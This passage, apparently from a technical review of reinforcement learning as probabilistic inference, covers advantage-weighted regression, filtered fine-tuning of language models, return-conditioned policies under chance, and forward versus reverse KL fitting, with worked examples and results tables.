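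Peng and colleagues also reuse old data. Each round adds about 2,000 new samples to a replay buffer that holds the latest 50,000, so μ is a mixture of roughly the last 25 policies. The penalty therefore measures how far the new policy is from this mixture, and no term keeps the new policy near the first one. A larger buffer changes more slowly, which makes training steadier but slows progress.

Advantage-Weighted Regression fixes the temperature β at 0.05 instead of solving for the multiplier in each round. Weights can then become enormous, since a difference of 1 in advantage changes a weight by a factor of 485 million. To keep training stable, the method caps every weight at 20, which an advantage of 0.15 is enough to reach.

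The limit can change the target considerably. With the reference model's expected reward of 0.5 as the baseline, the three answers have advantages of −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Without the limit, C would get nearly all the probability. The limit gives B and C the same weight of 20, while A's weight is close to zero, so the new policy gives 0.75 to B and 0.25 to C. This is the filtered distribution for rewards of at least 1. Clipping the weights therefore acts like filtering with a threshold that rises with the policy's average reward. If the next round uses only fresh samples, the baseline rises to 1.25, B falls below it, and C receives about 99.9% of the probability.

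### Results and later methods

Peng and colleagues tested advantage-weighted regression (AWR) on standard simulated control tasks. They compared it with PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC), and their own implementation of reward-weighted regression (RWR). SAC learns action values and reuses old data efficiently. The table gives average final returns over five training runs.

| Task | PPO | SAC | RWR | AWR |
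|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,161 | 5,909 | 181 | 5,067 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,920 | 9,297 | 1,400 | 9,136 |
| Hopper | 1,391 | 2,769 | 605 | 3,405 |
| Humanoid | 695 | 8,048 | 509 | 4,996 |
| LunarLander | 121 | not applicable | 185 | 229 |
| Walker2d | 2,617 | 5,805 | 406 | 5,813 |

AWR beat RWR by a wide margin on every task except LunarLander, where the gap was smaller. On most of the other tasks it came close to SAC or surpassed it, but it needed more data and fell well short on Humanoid. In a harder test, simulated characters imitated recorded movements. AWR scored 0.77 out of 1 on a humanoid's spinning kick, compared with 0.70 for PPO and 0.05 for RWR. All three scored 0.86 on a dog's trot, so RWR failed only on some tasks.

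Peng and colleagues also removed parts of the algorithm one at a time. The replay buffer and the baseline mattered most. Without old data, training became unstable, possibly because the network overfitted the small recent batch. Replacing the smoothed estimates of return with simple sums of observed rewards hurt performance less. In tests with buffers from 5,000 to 500,000 samples, training was unstable with the smallest buffers and stable but slow with the largest. The gain over RWR therefore came largely from changes that don't alter the ideal update for a given μ.

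In a separate experiment, AWR learned from fixed datasets of a million steps, with no further interaction, and performed as well as or better than the policies that produced the data. Methods that learn action values often perform poorly in this setting because they overestimate the value of actions missing from the data, whereas AWR trains only on actions in the data. The main gap in the evidence is the lack of a comparison with MPO, one of the most closely related methods, which Peng and colleagues left out because they couldn't reproduce its published results.

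These results are now mainly of historical interest. In *Q-Value Weighted Regression*, Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues (2021) explained why AWR needs so much data. In continuous control, a system almost never visits the same state twice, so the buffer holds only one action for each state. A network flexible enough to tell all the states apart then maximizes the weighted likelihood by giving each of those actions a probability of one, whether its weight is 0.05 or 20, and so reproduces the buffer's actions. The convergence theorem avoids this problem because its exact update compares all the actions in every state.

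*Q-Value Weighted Regression: Reinforcement Learning with Limited Data* demonstrated AWR's failure with a game in which the player flips one of N bits at each of five steps, gaining a point for turning a 0 into a 1 and losing one for the reverse. AWR began to deteriorate at 8 bits, and with 20 to 30 it struggled to flip even one bit correctly. The paper's replacement, QWR, trains a network to estimate Q(s, a), samples several actions for each stored state, and weights each action by its estimated advantage. QWR still played well at 30 bits. With 100,000 interactions, it also matched SAC on simulated control tasks.

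The basic method is still used in robotics. *TOPReward* (2026) uses a model's token probabilities to estimate a robot's progress. It turns these estimates into weights for 50 demonstrations of each of six tasks, and fine-tunes a pretrained robot policy on the weighted demonstrations. Weighted imitation did better than plain imitation of the same demonstrations on all six tasks, but the size of the gain is uncertain because there were only ten trials per task.

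### Fine-tuning language models on filtered samples

For language models, the simplest version gives a weight of 1 to every reply that passes a check and 0 to the rest. Weighted imitation is then ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the replies that passed. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* describes several methods of this kind. STaR (2022) trains a model on reasoning that led to correct answers, and ReST-EM (2024) uses pass-or-fail feedback in an explicit EM procedure. RAFT (2023) instead ranks outputs by reward and trains on the highest-ranked ones.

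If the fit is exact, one round produces the filtered distribution, which is the posterior. Further rounds change nothing, because every new sample passes the filter and gets weight 1. The posterior also has the highest possible success rate, so inferring it and maximizing the likelihood of success give the same result here.

Further rounds help only because real training falls short of this ideal. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of solving it at least once in 100 tries. If training on other problems raises its success rate to one in 50, that chance rises to 87%, and in the next round the model can learn from a problem it probably failed to solve in the first.

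Repetition can also eliminate valid outputs. In the earlier five-output example, the filtered distribution gives the rarest valid output a probability of 0.20. Ten passing samples miss it about 11% of the time, and a model fitted exactly to those ten would never produce it again. The flaw that Kozakowski and colleagues found in AWR can also appear here. If only one reply to a prompt passes, the best fit to the data is to give that reply every time. Drawing many replies per prompt reduces both problems.

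*CUA-Master* (2026) describes one way to limit drift when training agents to operate computers. Each round adds newly verified runs to those from all earlier rounds, then fine-tunes the original model, rather than the latest version, on the whole set. Some of the data still come from improved models, so the target isn't exactly the original model conditioned on success. A final stage of reinforcement learning is meant to get the agent past a plateau in its abilities.

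Qin and Springenberg state a broader claim in the title of their 2025 paper, *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning (and Can Be Improved)*. The EM bound gives one sense in which this is true. Let q be the distribution of the curated examples, all of which pass. Then, for any policy π,

log(success rate of π) ≥ average under q of [log π(x) − log q(x)]

Supervised fine-tuning on the examples raises the right-hand side, and so a lower bound on the success rate. The gap between the two sides is KL(q, π conditioned on success). It is zero when the model's successes have the same relative odds as the examples, and it can grow as training changes those odds. Reweighting the examples to match the model's current odds, or collecting new ones, makes the bound tight again.

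Fine-tuning on fixed examples, though, favours some successful policies over others. In the five-output example, a policy that always gives the first valid output passes every time, but its lower bound is minus infinity because it never produces the other two valid outputs. Among policies that always pass, fine-tuning selects the one that matches the examples. If people wrote the examples, that policy reproduces the odds in their writing, which may differ greatly from the reference model's. *PriFT* (2026), which cites Qin and Springenberg, uses the pretrained model's prior to guide supervised fine-tuning.

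## Conditioning when outcomes depend on chance

Weighted regression learns from what followed each action, but a good result may have been due to luck. So far, the policy's choices have mostly determined the reward. When the environment adds randomness, conditioning on optimality and KL-regularized reward maximization have different targets, and no choice of β makes them agree in general.

### A gamble and a safe action

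Suppose a policy chooses between two actions. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The gamble gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.25 and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.75. The reference model takes each action half the time, and β = 1.

| Method | Weight on safe action | Weight on gamble | Probability of gambling | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.875 |
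| Conditioning on optimality | 2.72 | 5.77 | 68% | 0.83 |
| KL-regularized maximization | 2.72 | 2.12 | 44% | 0.89 |
| Maximizer | – | – | 0% | 1 |
| Conditioning on a return of 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 100% | 0.75 |

Conditioning on optimality gives a lower expected reward than using the reference model unchanged. After subtracting the KL penalty, the conditioned policy scores 0.76, compared with 0.875 for the reference model and 0.88 for the best policy.

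Conditioning multiplies the probability of each complete course of events by exp(reward), so an action's weight is the average of exp(reward) over its outcomes. For the gamble, this is 0.25 × 20.09 + 0.75 × 1 = 5.77. KL-regularized maximization averages the reward first and then takes the exponential, which gives exp(0.75) = 2.12. By Jensen's inequality, the weight from conditioning is always at least as large, and the two are equal only when the action's reward is certain.

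Conditioning on success changes the gamble's odds of winning as well as the choice of action. The posterior gives the safe action a probability of 0.32, a winning gamble 0.59 and a losing gamble 0.09, so under the posterior 87% of gambles win. A policy that copies the posterior's action probabilities gambles 68% of the time, but it still wins only a quarter of its gambles.

The size of the error depends on β. Conditioning gives the gamble the same value as a guaranteed reward of β log E[exp(r/β)], which is 1.75 at β = 1. When β is large compared with the spread of the rewards, this value is close to E[r] + Var(r)/(2β).

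| β | Gambles under conditioning | Gambles under KL-regularized maximization |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.6% | 49.4% |
| 1 | 68% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 38% |
| 0.1 | above 99.9% | 7.6% |

Conditioning favors the gamble whenever β is below about 3.8. As β approaches zero, conditioning selects the action with the highest possible reward, while KL-regularized maximization selects the action with the highest expected reward. These are different actions here, whereas both methods approached the maximizer when each answer had a fixed reward.

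K-learning, the exploration method described earlier, also averages the exponential of the reward, but over uncertainty that comes from missing information. The resulting optimism is useful because trying an uncertain action reveals whether the action is good. In the gamble, the odds are already known, so another try would reveal nothing new about them.

### Holding the environment fixed

Levine finds the same optimism in the backward calculation of soft values. With random transitions, exact inference gives

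Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

where the average is over the possible next states. One excellent next state can dominate this average even if it is unlikely and the other possibilities are terrible. An agent that follows these values may therefore take extreme risks.

Levine traces the problem to the assumption that the agent can control its environment. The posterior over trajectories changes the starting state and the environment's transition probabilities as well as the policy. It is the best distribution for an agent that can alter all of these, subject to a KL penalty. In the example, such an agent would raise the chance of winning from 25% to 87%. The gamble's average reward would then be 2.61, and subtracting the KL penalty of 0.86 gives the 1.75 that conditioning assigns to it.

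The optimistic formula is correct when the agent can choose the transition probabilities directly, as the controller does in Todorov's problems. An agent that can't change them, such as a gambler betting on a coin he can't bias, needs a different formula.

Levine's repair is to approximate the posterior using only distributions that keep the environment's true probabilities:

q(trajectory) = p(s_1) × the product over steps of π(a_t | s_t) × p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

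Only π can change. The evidence lower bound compares q with the reference model's distribution over trajectories, and both contain the same starting and transition probabilities. These cancel, which leaves

average under q of the sum over steps of [r(s_t, a_t)/β − log(π(a_t | s_t)/π0(a_t | s_t))]

Multiplying by β gives the expected return minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Levine derives this with a uniform reference model, but the cancellation works for any π0. At β = 1, the backward calculation becomes

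Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

The soft maximum over actions stays because the agent chooses its actions, but an ordinary average over next states replaces the optimistic one. In the gamble, the best policy is again to gamble 44% of the time.

When outcomes depend on chance, no policy can make the bound exact. Here log Z is 1.45, and the best available score is 0.88. The remaining gap of 0.56 is the reverse KL divergence from the posterior, under which 87% of gambles win, more than any policy can achieve. Copying the posterior's action probabilities leaves a larger gap of 0.68, because the copy loses many gambles that would be wins under the posterior.

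The result depends on the direction of the KL divergence. Minimizing the forward KL, with the environment held fixed, gives a policy with exactly the posterior's action probabilities, which gambles 68% of the time. Minimizing the reverse KL gives a policy that gambles 44% of the time.

Levine admits that fixing the dynamics is a somewhat unsatisfying departure from ordinary inference, then presents it as structured variational inference, a standard approximation method. Such restrictions usually make a calculation easier but less accurate. Here the restriction reflects what the agent can control, and removing it would bring the approximation closer to the posterior but make the policy worse.

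### Weighted regression and lucky samples

Weighted regression fits a policy by forward KL, so it can have this problem. Suppose a developer samples both actions many times and weights each sample by the exponential of the return it received. Winning gambles get a weight of 20.09 and losing ones get 1. Gambles have an average weight of 5.77, so the fitted policy gambles 68% of the time. The error compounds if each new policy supplies the data for the next round.

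| Weight on each sample | Gambles after 1 round | After 5 rounds | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| exp(sampled return) | 68% | 98% | always |
| Sampled return | 43% | 19% | never |
| exp(expected return) | 44% | 22% | never |

Weighting samples by the return itself avoids the error because the sampled returns average to the expected return. Luck still determines which samples get weight, and only winning gambles get any, but over many samples the action's total weight is correct.

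The third method also works, but it requires estimating each action's expected return before taking the exponential. A network trained to predict returns with a squared-error loss will learn this estimate if it has enough data and averages over outcomes. If it memorized each sample's return instead, the error would reappear.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) uses one of these versions in its derivation and the other in its algorithm. In the derivation, Peng and colleagues treat the return as a fixed quantity for each state and action, which is correct if it means the expected return. The resulting formula for the best policy takes the exponential of an expected advantage. The published algorithm instead takes the exponential of an advantage computed from each trajectory in the data. These updates differ when the environment is random.

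To reduce variance, Peng and colleagues usually replace the plain sum of observed rewards with TD(λ), an estimate that combines observed rewards with the value network's predictions. This also removes some of the luck from later steps, but the next reward and the next state still come from a single sample. The gamble has only one step, so there is no luck from later steps for TD(λ) to remove.

The cap on the weights changes the result more. At AWR's settings, β = 0.05 and a maximum weight of 20, exact expected advantages would reduce gambling to 0.7% after one round, while sampled advantages without the cap would make the policy gamble almost every time. With the cap, a winning gamble has a weight of 20 and a losing one has a weight near 0, so the gamble's average weight is 5. If every round uses fresh samples, the policy settles at gambling about 32% of the time, because the safe action's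 weight is also 5 at that rate. The cap therefore prevents near-constant gambling but doesn't restore the target in the derivation.

AWR's good results on simulated locomotion provide little evidence about this error, because standard locomotion benchmarks are deterministic or nearly so, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba point out in work discussed below. An action that once led to a high return in such a task will usually do so again.

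### Policies that aim for a chosen return

A related family of methods omits the weights and trains a model to predict each action in a dataset from the state and the return that followed. To choose an action, the developer gives the model the current state and a high return, then uses the action it predicts. A well-known example is Decision Transformer, which applies the architecture of language models to sequences of states, actions and returns.

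Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, show that with unlimited data this is Bayesian conditioning. If μ is the policy that produced the data and g is the requested return, the learned policy is

π(a | s, g) = μ(a | s) × p(g | s, a) ÷ p(g | s)

In this example, requesting a return of 3 always produces the gamble, and requesting a return of 1 always produces the safe action. The method therefore gives the best policy here only if the developer already knows which return to request.

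Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a guarantee under three conditions. The data must contain the requested return with probability at least α from every starting state. Each reward and transition must match a deterministic rule except with probability at most ε. Finally, the request must be updated consistently, so that after a reward of 2 a request for 10 becomes a request for 8. The shortfall between the requested and the achieved return is then at most

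ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the number of steps. In a fully deterministic environment, the shortfall is zero for any return that occurs in the data, so requesting the highest achievable return gives an optimal policy.

A small ε doesn't guarantee good performance if the requested return is rare. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.99, while another gives 1 with probability 0.01 and otherwise 0, and the data contain both equally often. Conditioning on a return of 1 always selects the second action, whose expected reward is 0.01. Each action's outcome matches a deterministic rule at least 99% of the time, but a return of 1 appears in only 0.5% of the data, so the bound is 2.02, which guarantees nothing because returns never exceed 1.

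In that case a request for 0.99 would help. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also give an example in which no request works. One action gives a return of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, but the data contain the better action only 10% of the time. The two actions therefore produce equally many returns of 1, so a request for 1 selects each half the time and gets an average return of 0.5 instead of 0.9. This failure comes from too weak an update rather than from optimism about luck. Conditioning raised the better action's probability from 10% to 50%, but a single round was not enough to overcome its rarity in the data. A second round would raise it to 90%.

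Even without chance, return-conditioning may need an impractical amount of data. In one deterministic example with H steps, the first choice leads to a good branch or a bad one. The actions that earn a total return of k have a probability of about 0.1^k in the good branch and 0.25^k in the bad branch, so conditioning on most returns makes the bad branch more likely. Only a return above H/2 identifies the good branch, and collecting an example takes on the order of 10^(H/2) trajectories, or ten billion for 20 steps. Dynamic programming needs data on the individual transitions, not a complete trajectory that combines all the right ones. Brandfonbrener and colleagues conclude that return-conditioning is unlikely to be a general solution, though it shows promise in deterministic environments with good data.

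### Separating skill from luck

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show that conditioning a policy on the best achievable expected return can still fail. In their example, one action always gives a return of 1. A second gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. A third is also a gamble, and the data contain all three equally often. One-third of the trajectories with a return of 1 used the second action. A policy trained to reproduce those trajectories therefore has an expected return of 2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5, or about −0.17, however much data it is trained on.

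They also prove that a model trained with unlimited data can achieve a goal consistently if and only if conditioning on the goal leaves the environment's transition probabilities unchanged. A return of 3 in the earlier gamble doesn't meet this condition, because conditioning on it raises the probability of winning from 25% to 100%. The goal "the agent took the safe action" does, because conditioning on it doesn't change the gamble's odds.

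Their method, ESPER, searches for descriptions of trajectories that pass the test. One network assigns each trajectory to a cluster. Its training rewards clusters that help predict the agent's actions and penalizes clusters that help another network predict the environment's next state. ESPER calculates the average return in each cluster and trains a policy conditioned on those averages. In the earlier gamble, ideal clusters would separate safe actions, with an average return of 1, from gambles, with an average of 0.75. Conditioning on a return of 1 would select the safe action without counting any lucky wins.

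Paster and colleagues compared ESPER with ordinary return-conditioning and CQL, a method that learns action values from fixed data. The maximum expected return in each task was 1.

| Task | Return-conditioning | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These results are averages over three runs on tasks that Paster and colleagues designed to include chance. They support the diagnosis well, because the simplest task isolates luck, and even unlimited data can't help there. They are weaker evidence that ESPER would find suitable clusters in a large environment, where skill and luck are harder to tell apart.

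### Repeated conditioning on different goals

Upside-down reinforcement learning applies this kind of conditioning repeatedly. The agent acts on a command, such as reaching a certain state within a set number of steps, and the developer relabels each trajectory with the goal it actually reached. The next policy learns which actions led to which goals and collects more data.

Relabelling turns a failed attempt at one goal into an example of reaching another. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) show in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* why this can fail when transitions are random. Each update multiplies an action's probability by its chance of reaching the goal, as in reward-weighted regression. But relabelling mixes data from all the commands, so the probability being multiplied is an average over policies for different goals.

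The example has two goals and two actions. Each action reaches its own goal with probability 0.6 and the other goal with probability 0.4, and the agent receives each goal as a command equally often. The best policy always takes the action that matches the command, and succeeds 60% of the time. If the policy starts by choosing actions uniformly at random, one update raises the probability of the matching action to 0.6. But averaged over both commands, each action still has probability 0.5, so every later update gives 0.6 again and the success rate stays at 52%.

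Starting from the best policy doesn't help, because the first update reduces its success rate from 60% to 52%. Reward-weighted regression for one goal alone would keep each round's gain and choose the matching action about 98% of the time after ten rounds. If the actions always reached their goals, one update would be enough for both commands. Štrupl and colleagues note that the original proposal intended this procedure only for deterministic environments, although later implementations tried it on random ones.

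Štrupl and Szehr (2025) prove in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that behaviour is near-optimal if the transition probabilities are close enough to deterministic ones. They also estimate explicitly how errors depend on those probabilities, and their analysis includes decision transformers that collect new data during training. These results don't fix the method for environments in which chance matters a great deal.

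### An agent's own actions are not evidence

A model can also go wrong by conditioning on its own past actions. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

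The model works as a predictor. Before the expert acts, each box is equally likely to contain the prize. Once the expert opens box 1, the model correctly predicts a prize, because the choice reveals what the expert knew.

Now suppose the model selects the box. It selects box 1 with probability 0.5, adds this choice to its record, and applies the same rule. It then predicts a prize with certainty, as it would have for box 2. The real probability is still 0.5, because the choice did not depend on where the prize was.

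Ortega and colleagues resolve this by treating the agent's action as an intervention, which they write as do(a). The action can affect what happens next, but it gives no information about anything that came before it. If θ stands for the hidden position of the prize and o for what the agent sees after acting, the two updates are

treating the action as evidence: p(θ | a, o) ∝ p(θ) × p(a | θ) × p(o | θ, a)

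treating it as an intervention: p(θ | do(a), o) ∝ p(θ) × p(o | θ, a)

The second update leaves out p(a | θ), which accounts for the expert's reason for choosing that box. The agent can still learn from the result. If it opens box 1 and finds the frog, it can infer that the prize is in box 2. Acting on beliefs updated this way amounts to Thompson sampling.

The correct update depends on which event caused which. If the agent's choice of box determined where the prize went, the choice would be good evidence of the prize's position. The designer needs to know the causal structure, because records of choices and outcomes alone aren't enough to determine it.

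Conditioning on a goal can cause the same error. Ortega and colleagues argue that setting a desired return is an action by the agent. If the return depends on a hidden fact, conditioning on the return shifts the probability of that fact without any evidence. In the box example, conditioning on a prize leaves the choice of box at 50–50, but the model then predicts that the prize is in whichever box the agent picks.

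If the agent can observe the otherwise hidden fact, no error arises, because the action then adds no information about it. Ortega and colleagues add that rich observations often reveal the task well enough to limit the harm. An agent in a familiar, fully observed game may therefore do well with ordinary conditioning, while an agent that has to find out what a person wants is more prone to this error.

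### When language models face chance

The original equivalence still holds for a language model that writes one reply and receives a fixed score for it. One exception is a method that takes the exponential of individual human ratings, because raters may disagree about the same text. Such a method would favour divisive replies over less divisive ones with the same average rating.

In dialogue and tool use, a transcript may contain a user's answers, search results or error messages, none of which the model chooses. This limits Korbak and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning should aim at a posterior over texts. A posterior over whole transcripts would also make cooperative users and helpful search results more likely than they really are. Since the model controls only its own messages, the target has to be a separate distribution over those messages for each situation, with user and tool responses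 left at their real probabilities.

Self-generated evidence matters here too. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that announces cheeseburgers, accepts a correction that the menu has tacos, and then announces cheeseburgers again. In most training text, someone who states what is on a menu has some reason to know. If a model treats its own guess the same way, it uses the guess as evidence that the guess is correct. Conditioning on earlier tokens is still the right way to reproduce the distribution of text, but it is a mistake to use the result to predict a world that the writer of those tokens knew nothing about.

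Luck distorts conditioning less when rewards are pass-or-fail. If success is worth 1 and failure 0, the average of exp(r/β) rises with the probability of success, so conditioning ranks actions correctly at every β. But it still doesn't maximize the success rate. Suppose an agent uses two tools equally often, and one leads to success 90% of the time and the other 45%. Keeping only successful transcripts makes the first tool twice as common as the second, and a policy trained on them succeeds 75% of the time. KL-regularized maximization with a very small β would choose the first tool almost every time and succeed about 90% of the time.

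### Agentic Monte Carlo's treatment of chance

Agentic Monte Carlo runs many copies of an agent and duplicates the promising ones to sample from a posterior over complete runs. Hwang and colleagues count the environment's responses as part of the policy, so reweighting runs by exp(r/β) changes the probabilities of those responses too. The target is therefore the optimistic posterior, without Levine's correction.

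Whether this is a mistake depends on what happens to the discarded runs. In the gamble, 15 copies of the reference model produce at least one win about 86.5% of the time. If the copies run in a simulator or on a website where abandoned attempts have no consequences, the user can keep the winning run and benefit from the luck. If each copy spends real money, discarding a losing run doesn't recover the loss. Repeating the winning run's actions elsewhere doesn't preserve the luck either, since the new gamble wins only 25% of the time.

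Hwang and colleagues' benchmarks allow parallel attempts, and their main scores come from the best run. This suits tasks such as finding a product before deciding whether to buy it. The scores don't measure how well the agent would do if it had only one attempt and every action counted.

The method's approximations also affect how it handles chance outcomes. Its exact weights use the soft value, which is 1.75 for the gamble at β = 1. But with representative data, the value network would predict the gamble's plain future reward, 0.75, which favours the safe action, as Levine's repair does.

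But the training data aren't representative, because Hwang and colleagues sample three or eight runs per task and train only on the one with the highest reward. With three runs of the reference model, the selected gambles return about 2.6 on average, so the network's estimate is higher than the soft value. They describe the selection as a hard maximum that approximates the soft one. On the science benchmark, a closer approximation to the soft value scored 0.332 and the simpler training scored 0.347, so the choice made little difference there.

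They also prove that resampling the runs never lowers the pool's average reward, assuming exact soft values and a pass-or-fail reward at the end. The result can fail with graded rewards, because soft values may then rank runs differently from their expected rewards. In a large pool, resampling just after each run has chosen whether to gamble, but before the gamble's outcome is known, raises the share of runs that gambled from 50% to 68% and lowers the pool's expected reward from 0.875 to 0.83.

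## Fitting the target with a model that cannot match it

When outcomes depend on chance, conditioning and KL-regularized maximization have different targets. Even two methods with the same target can learn different policies if the model can't match that target. Weighted imitation minimizes the forward KL, KL(target, policy), while policy optimization minimizes the reverse KL, KL(policy, target). Both are zero when the policy matches the target exactly. If no setting of the model's parameters gives an exact match, the model is misspecified, and very different policies can minimize the two divergences.

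### An email in two languages

Suppose a model writes short emails. It chooses English or French for the greeting and then for the body, and an email passes if the two match. The reference model makes both choices at random, so each of the four combinations has probability 0.25. The filtered distribution has two peaks, with probability 0.5 on all-English emails and 0.5 on all-French ones. Now suppose the model has to choose the language of the body without seeing the greeting, so it can't represent the link between the two choices.

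The best forward-KL fit matches the target's frequency for each language in the greeting and in the body, which is one half in every case. Weighted imitation therefore returns the reference model, and half the emails still fail. The same is true for any β if the target is the tilted distribution.

Policy optimization gives a different answer. If the model chooses English with probability a in both places, its score is

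a² + (1 − a)² − 2β × (log 2 − entropy of a choice with probability a)

| β | Tilted distribution passes | Best available policy: all English | All French | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 92% | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 98% | 0.96 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |
| 0.1 | above 99.9% | above 0.999 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

At β = 0.5 and above, the best available policy is the reference model. Below 0.5, two policies are equally good, one mostly English and the other mostly French, and training ends up with one of them. At β = 0.1, the policy passes almost every time but has lost a language that makes up half of the target.

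The random policy has a forward KL of log 2, about 0.69, from the filtered distribution and an infinite reverse KL. The policy that always writes English has an infinite forward KL and a reverse KL of log 2. If the model could see the greeting when it wrote the body, both methods would reach the tilted distribution exactly. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows the same contrast in simulations. A bell curve with two parameters fits a two-peaked target differently depending on the direction of the KL, while a distribution with a free probability for every outcome fits it well in both directions.

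A real language model has its own greeting as input, but not the outcome of the finished text. To match a filtered distribution, it must multiply the reference probability of each next token by the chance that a text continuing that way will succeed, and then rescale. For a proof, this requires assessing at every step whether the argument so far can be completed. Dymetman cites results showing that, for some simple checks, no model that generates text token by token can match the filtered distribution. Memorizing a single valid text is much easier, since the model only has to make one token very likely at each position.

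### Dymetman's 27 sequences

Dymetman tested this on a model small enough for exact calculation. It generates three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes if its first and third tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27. The reference model has mildly uneven, randomly generated probabilities, and its sequences pass about 35% of the time. The policy being trained is a bigram model, which chooses each token based only on the one before it, so the third token can depend on the first only through the second.

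Dymetman trained the policy by gradient ascent on expected reward minus the KL penalty, at several penalty strengths:

| 1/β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 10 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 20 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 100 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

The filtered distribution has an entropy of about 2.0. Dymetman also measured total variation distance, the share of probability one must move to turn one distribution into the other. At small β, the trained policy was about 0.67 from the filtered distribution, although a search found a bigram policy only 0.37 away. The trained policy's forward KL was about 6.3, compared with 1.02 for the best bigram policy on that measure. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight randomly generated reference models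 and found the same overall pattern in all eight.

The forward-KL fit passes only 39% of the time, barely more than the reference model. A developer who wants valid sequences would be unlikely to choose it, however close it is to the filtered distribution by other measures.

Misspecification, to which Dymetman attributes the collapse, explains only part of it. In a bigram policy that always passes, the second token has to determine the third, so the policy can produce at most three of the nine valid sequences. It can produce three by copying the first token twice, which gives 000, 111 and 222. If these keep their reference proportions, the policy always passes and is closer to the reference model than a policy that produces only 000, so its penalized reward is higher at every β. The three sequences make up about 51% of the filtered distribution and 000 alone about 33%, so at β = 0.1 the copying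 policy scores about 0.04 higher than the policy that produces only 000.

The bigram model's limits thus account for the loss of six valid sequences. The fall from three to one happened because gradient ascent converged to a policy that was not the best available.

A further test by Dymetman supports this reading. He replaced the bigram policy with one that can represent the filtered distribution exactly. When trained from the reference model at small β, the new policy still collapsed to a single sequence before it came near the target, because the early pressure towards valid outputs was so strong. Starting from a policy already trained at a moderate β substantially reduced the collapse. Dymetman calls this failure an optimization gap, to distinguish it from misspecification.

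The bigram policy can't represent the reference model either, because the reference model's third token depends on both earlier tokens. This differs from ordinary fine-tuning, where the language model normally starts as an exact copy of its reference model.

### Generative distributional control

Fitting a filtered distribution by forward KL is an older idea. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman used it in 2021 in generative distributional control. In the simplest case, the developer states a condition that every text must meet, and the target is the reference model conditioned on meeting it. As Kruszewski and colleagues describe the algorithm, it samples texts x from the current policy π and changes the log-probability of each in proportion to

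target(x)/π(x) − 1

A text that fails has a target probability of zero and gets −1. A text that passes gets a positive number if the policy produces it less often than the target does, and a negative number if the policy produces it more often. In the earlier five-output example, the first valid output has a target probability of 0.20. If the policy produces it half the time, the number is 0.2/0.5 − 1 = −0.6, so training makes this output less likely even though it is correct. An ordinary pass-or-fail reward never makes one correct answer less likely in order to favour another.

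The developer also needs the reference model's success rate to calculate the target probabilities, and can estimate it from the same samples. If all the samples came from the reference model, the method would reduce to fine-tuning on the replies that passed. Sampling from the improving policy wastes fewer samples and keeps supplying new replies during training, so the model is less likely to overfit to a fixed set.

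The ratio target(x)/π(x) can be huge for a text the policy almost never generates, which makes training unstable. Khalifa and colleagues dealt with this by sampling from a separate copy of the policy, which they updated only when the estimated divergence from the target had decreased.

### Changing the direction of fit

Interest in these methods has grown because training on pass-or-fail rewards often makes a model's outputs less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Training usually raises pass@1, but for large k the trained model sometimes does worse than the model it started from.

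Kruszewski and colleagues argue that the filtered distribution is the right target and that the reverse KL is to blame. Their argument has two premises, that the network can't match the target exactly, and that the reverse KL then puts probability on some correct answers and neglects others. Their remedy, α-DPG, keeps the filtered distribution as the target and changes the divergence. It uses the α-divergences, a family that runs from the forward KL at α = 0 to the reverse KL at α = 1. The update becomes

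(target(x)/π(x))^(1 − α) − 1

with a cap of 10 for stability. The table shows its value for three kinds of text.

| Text | α = 0 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, ten times rarer than in the target | 9 | 4.6 | 0.002 |
| Correct, 2.5 times more common than in the target | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| Incorrect | −1 | −1 | −1 |

When α is near 1, all correct texts get almost the same reward, so the update is nearly what an ordinary pass-or-fail reward would give and stops correcting the texts' relative probabilities.

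A three-output example from the same paper shows how α changes the ranking of policies. The target gives probability 0.5 each to the first and third outputs and none to the second. One policy is almost uniform, and another gives the three outputs probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. At α = 0, the almost uniform policy is closer to the target, with a divergence of 0.42 compared with 0.57. At α = 0.9, it is much further away, at 3.47 compared with 1.33, because it fails by producing the second output about a third of the time. As α approaches 1, the penalty for failing grows without limit, so any difference in success rate eventually outweighs differences in how policies balance the correct outputs.

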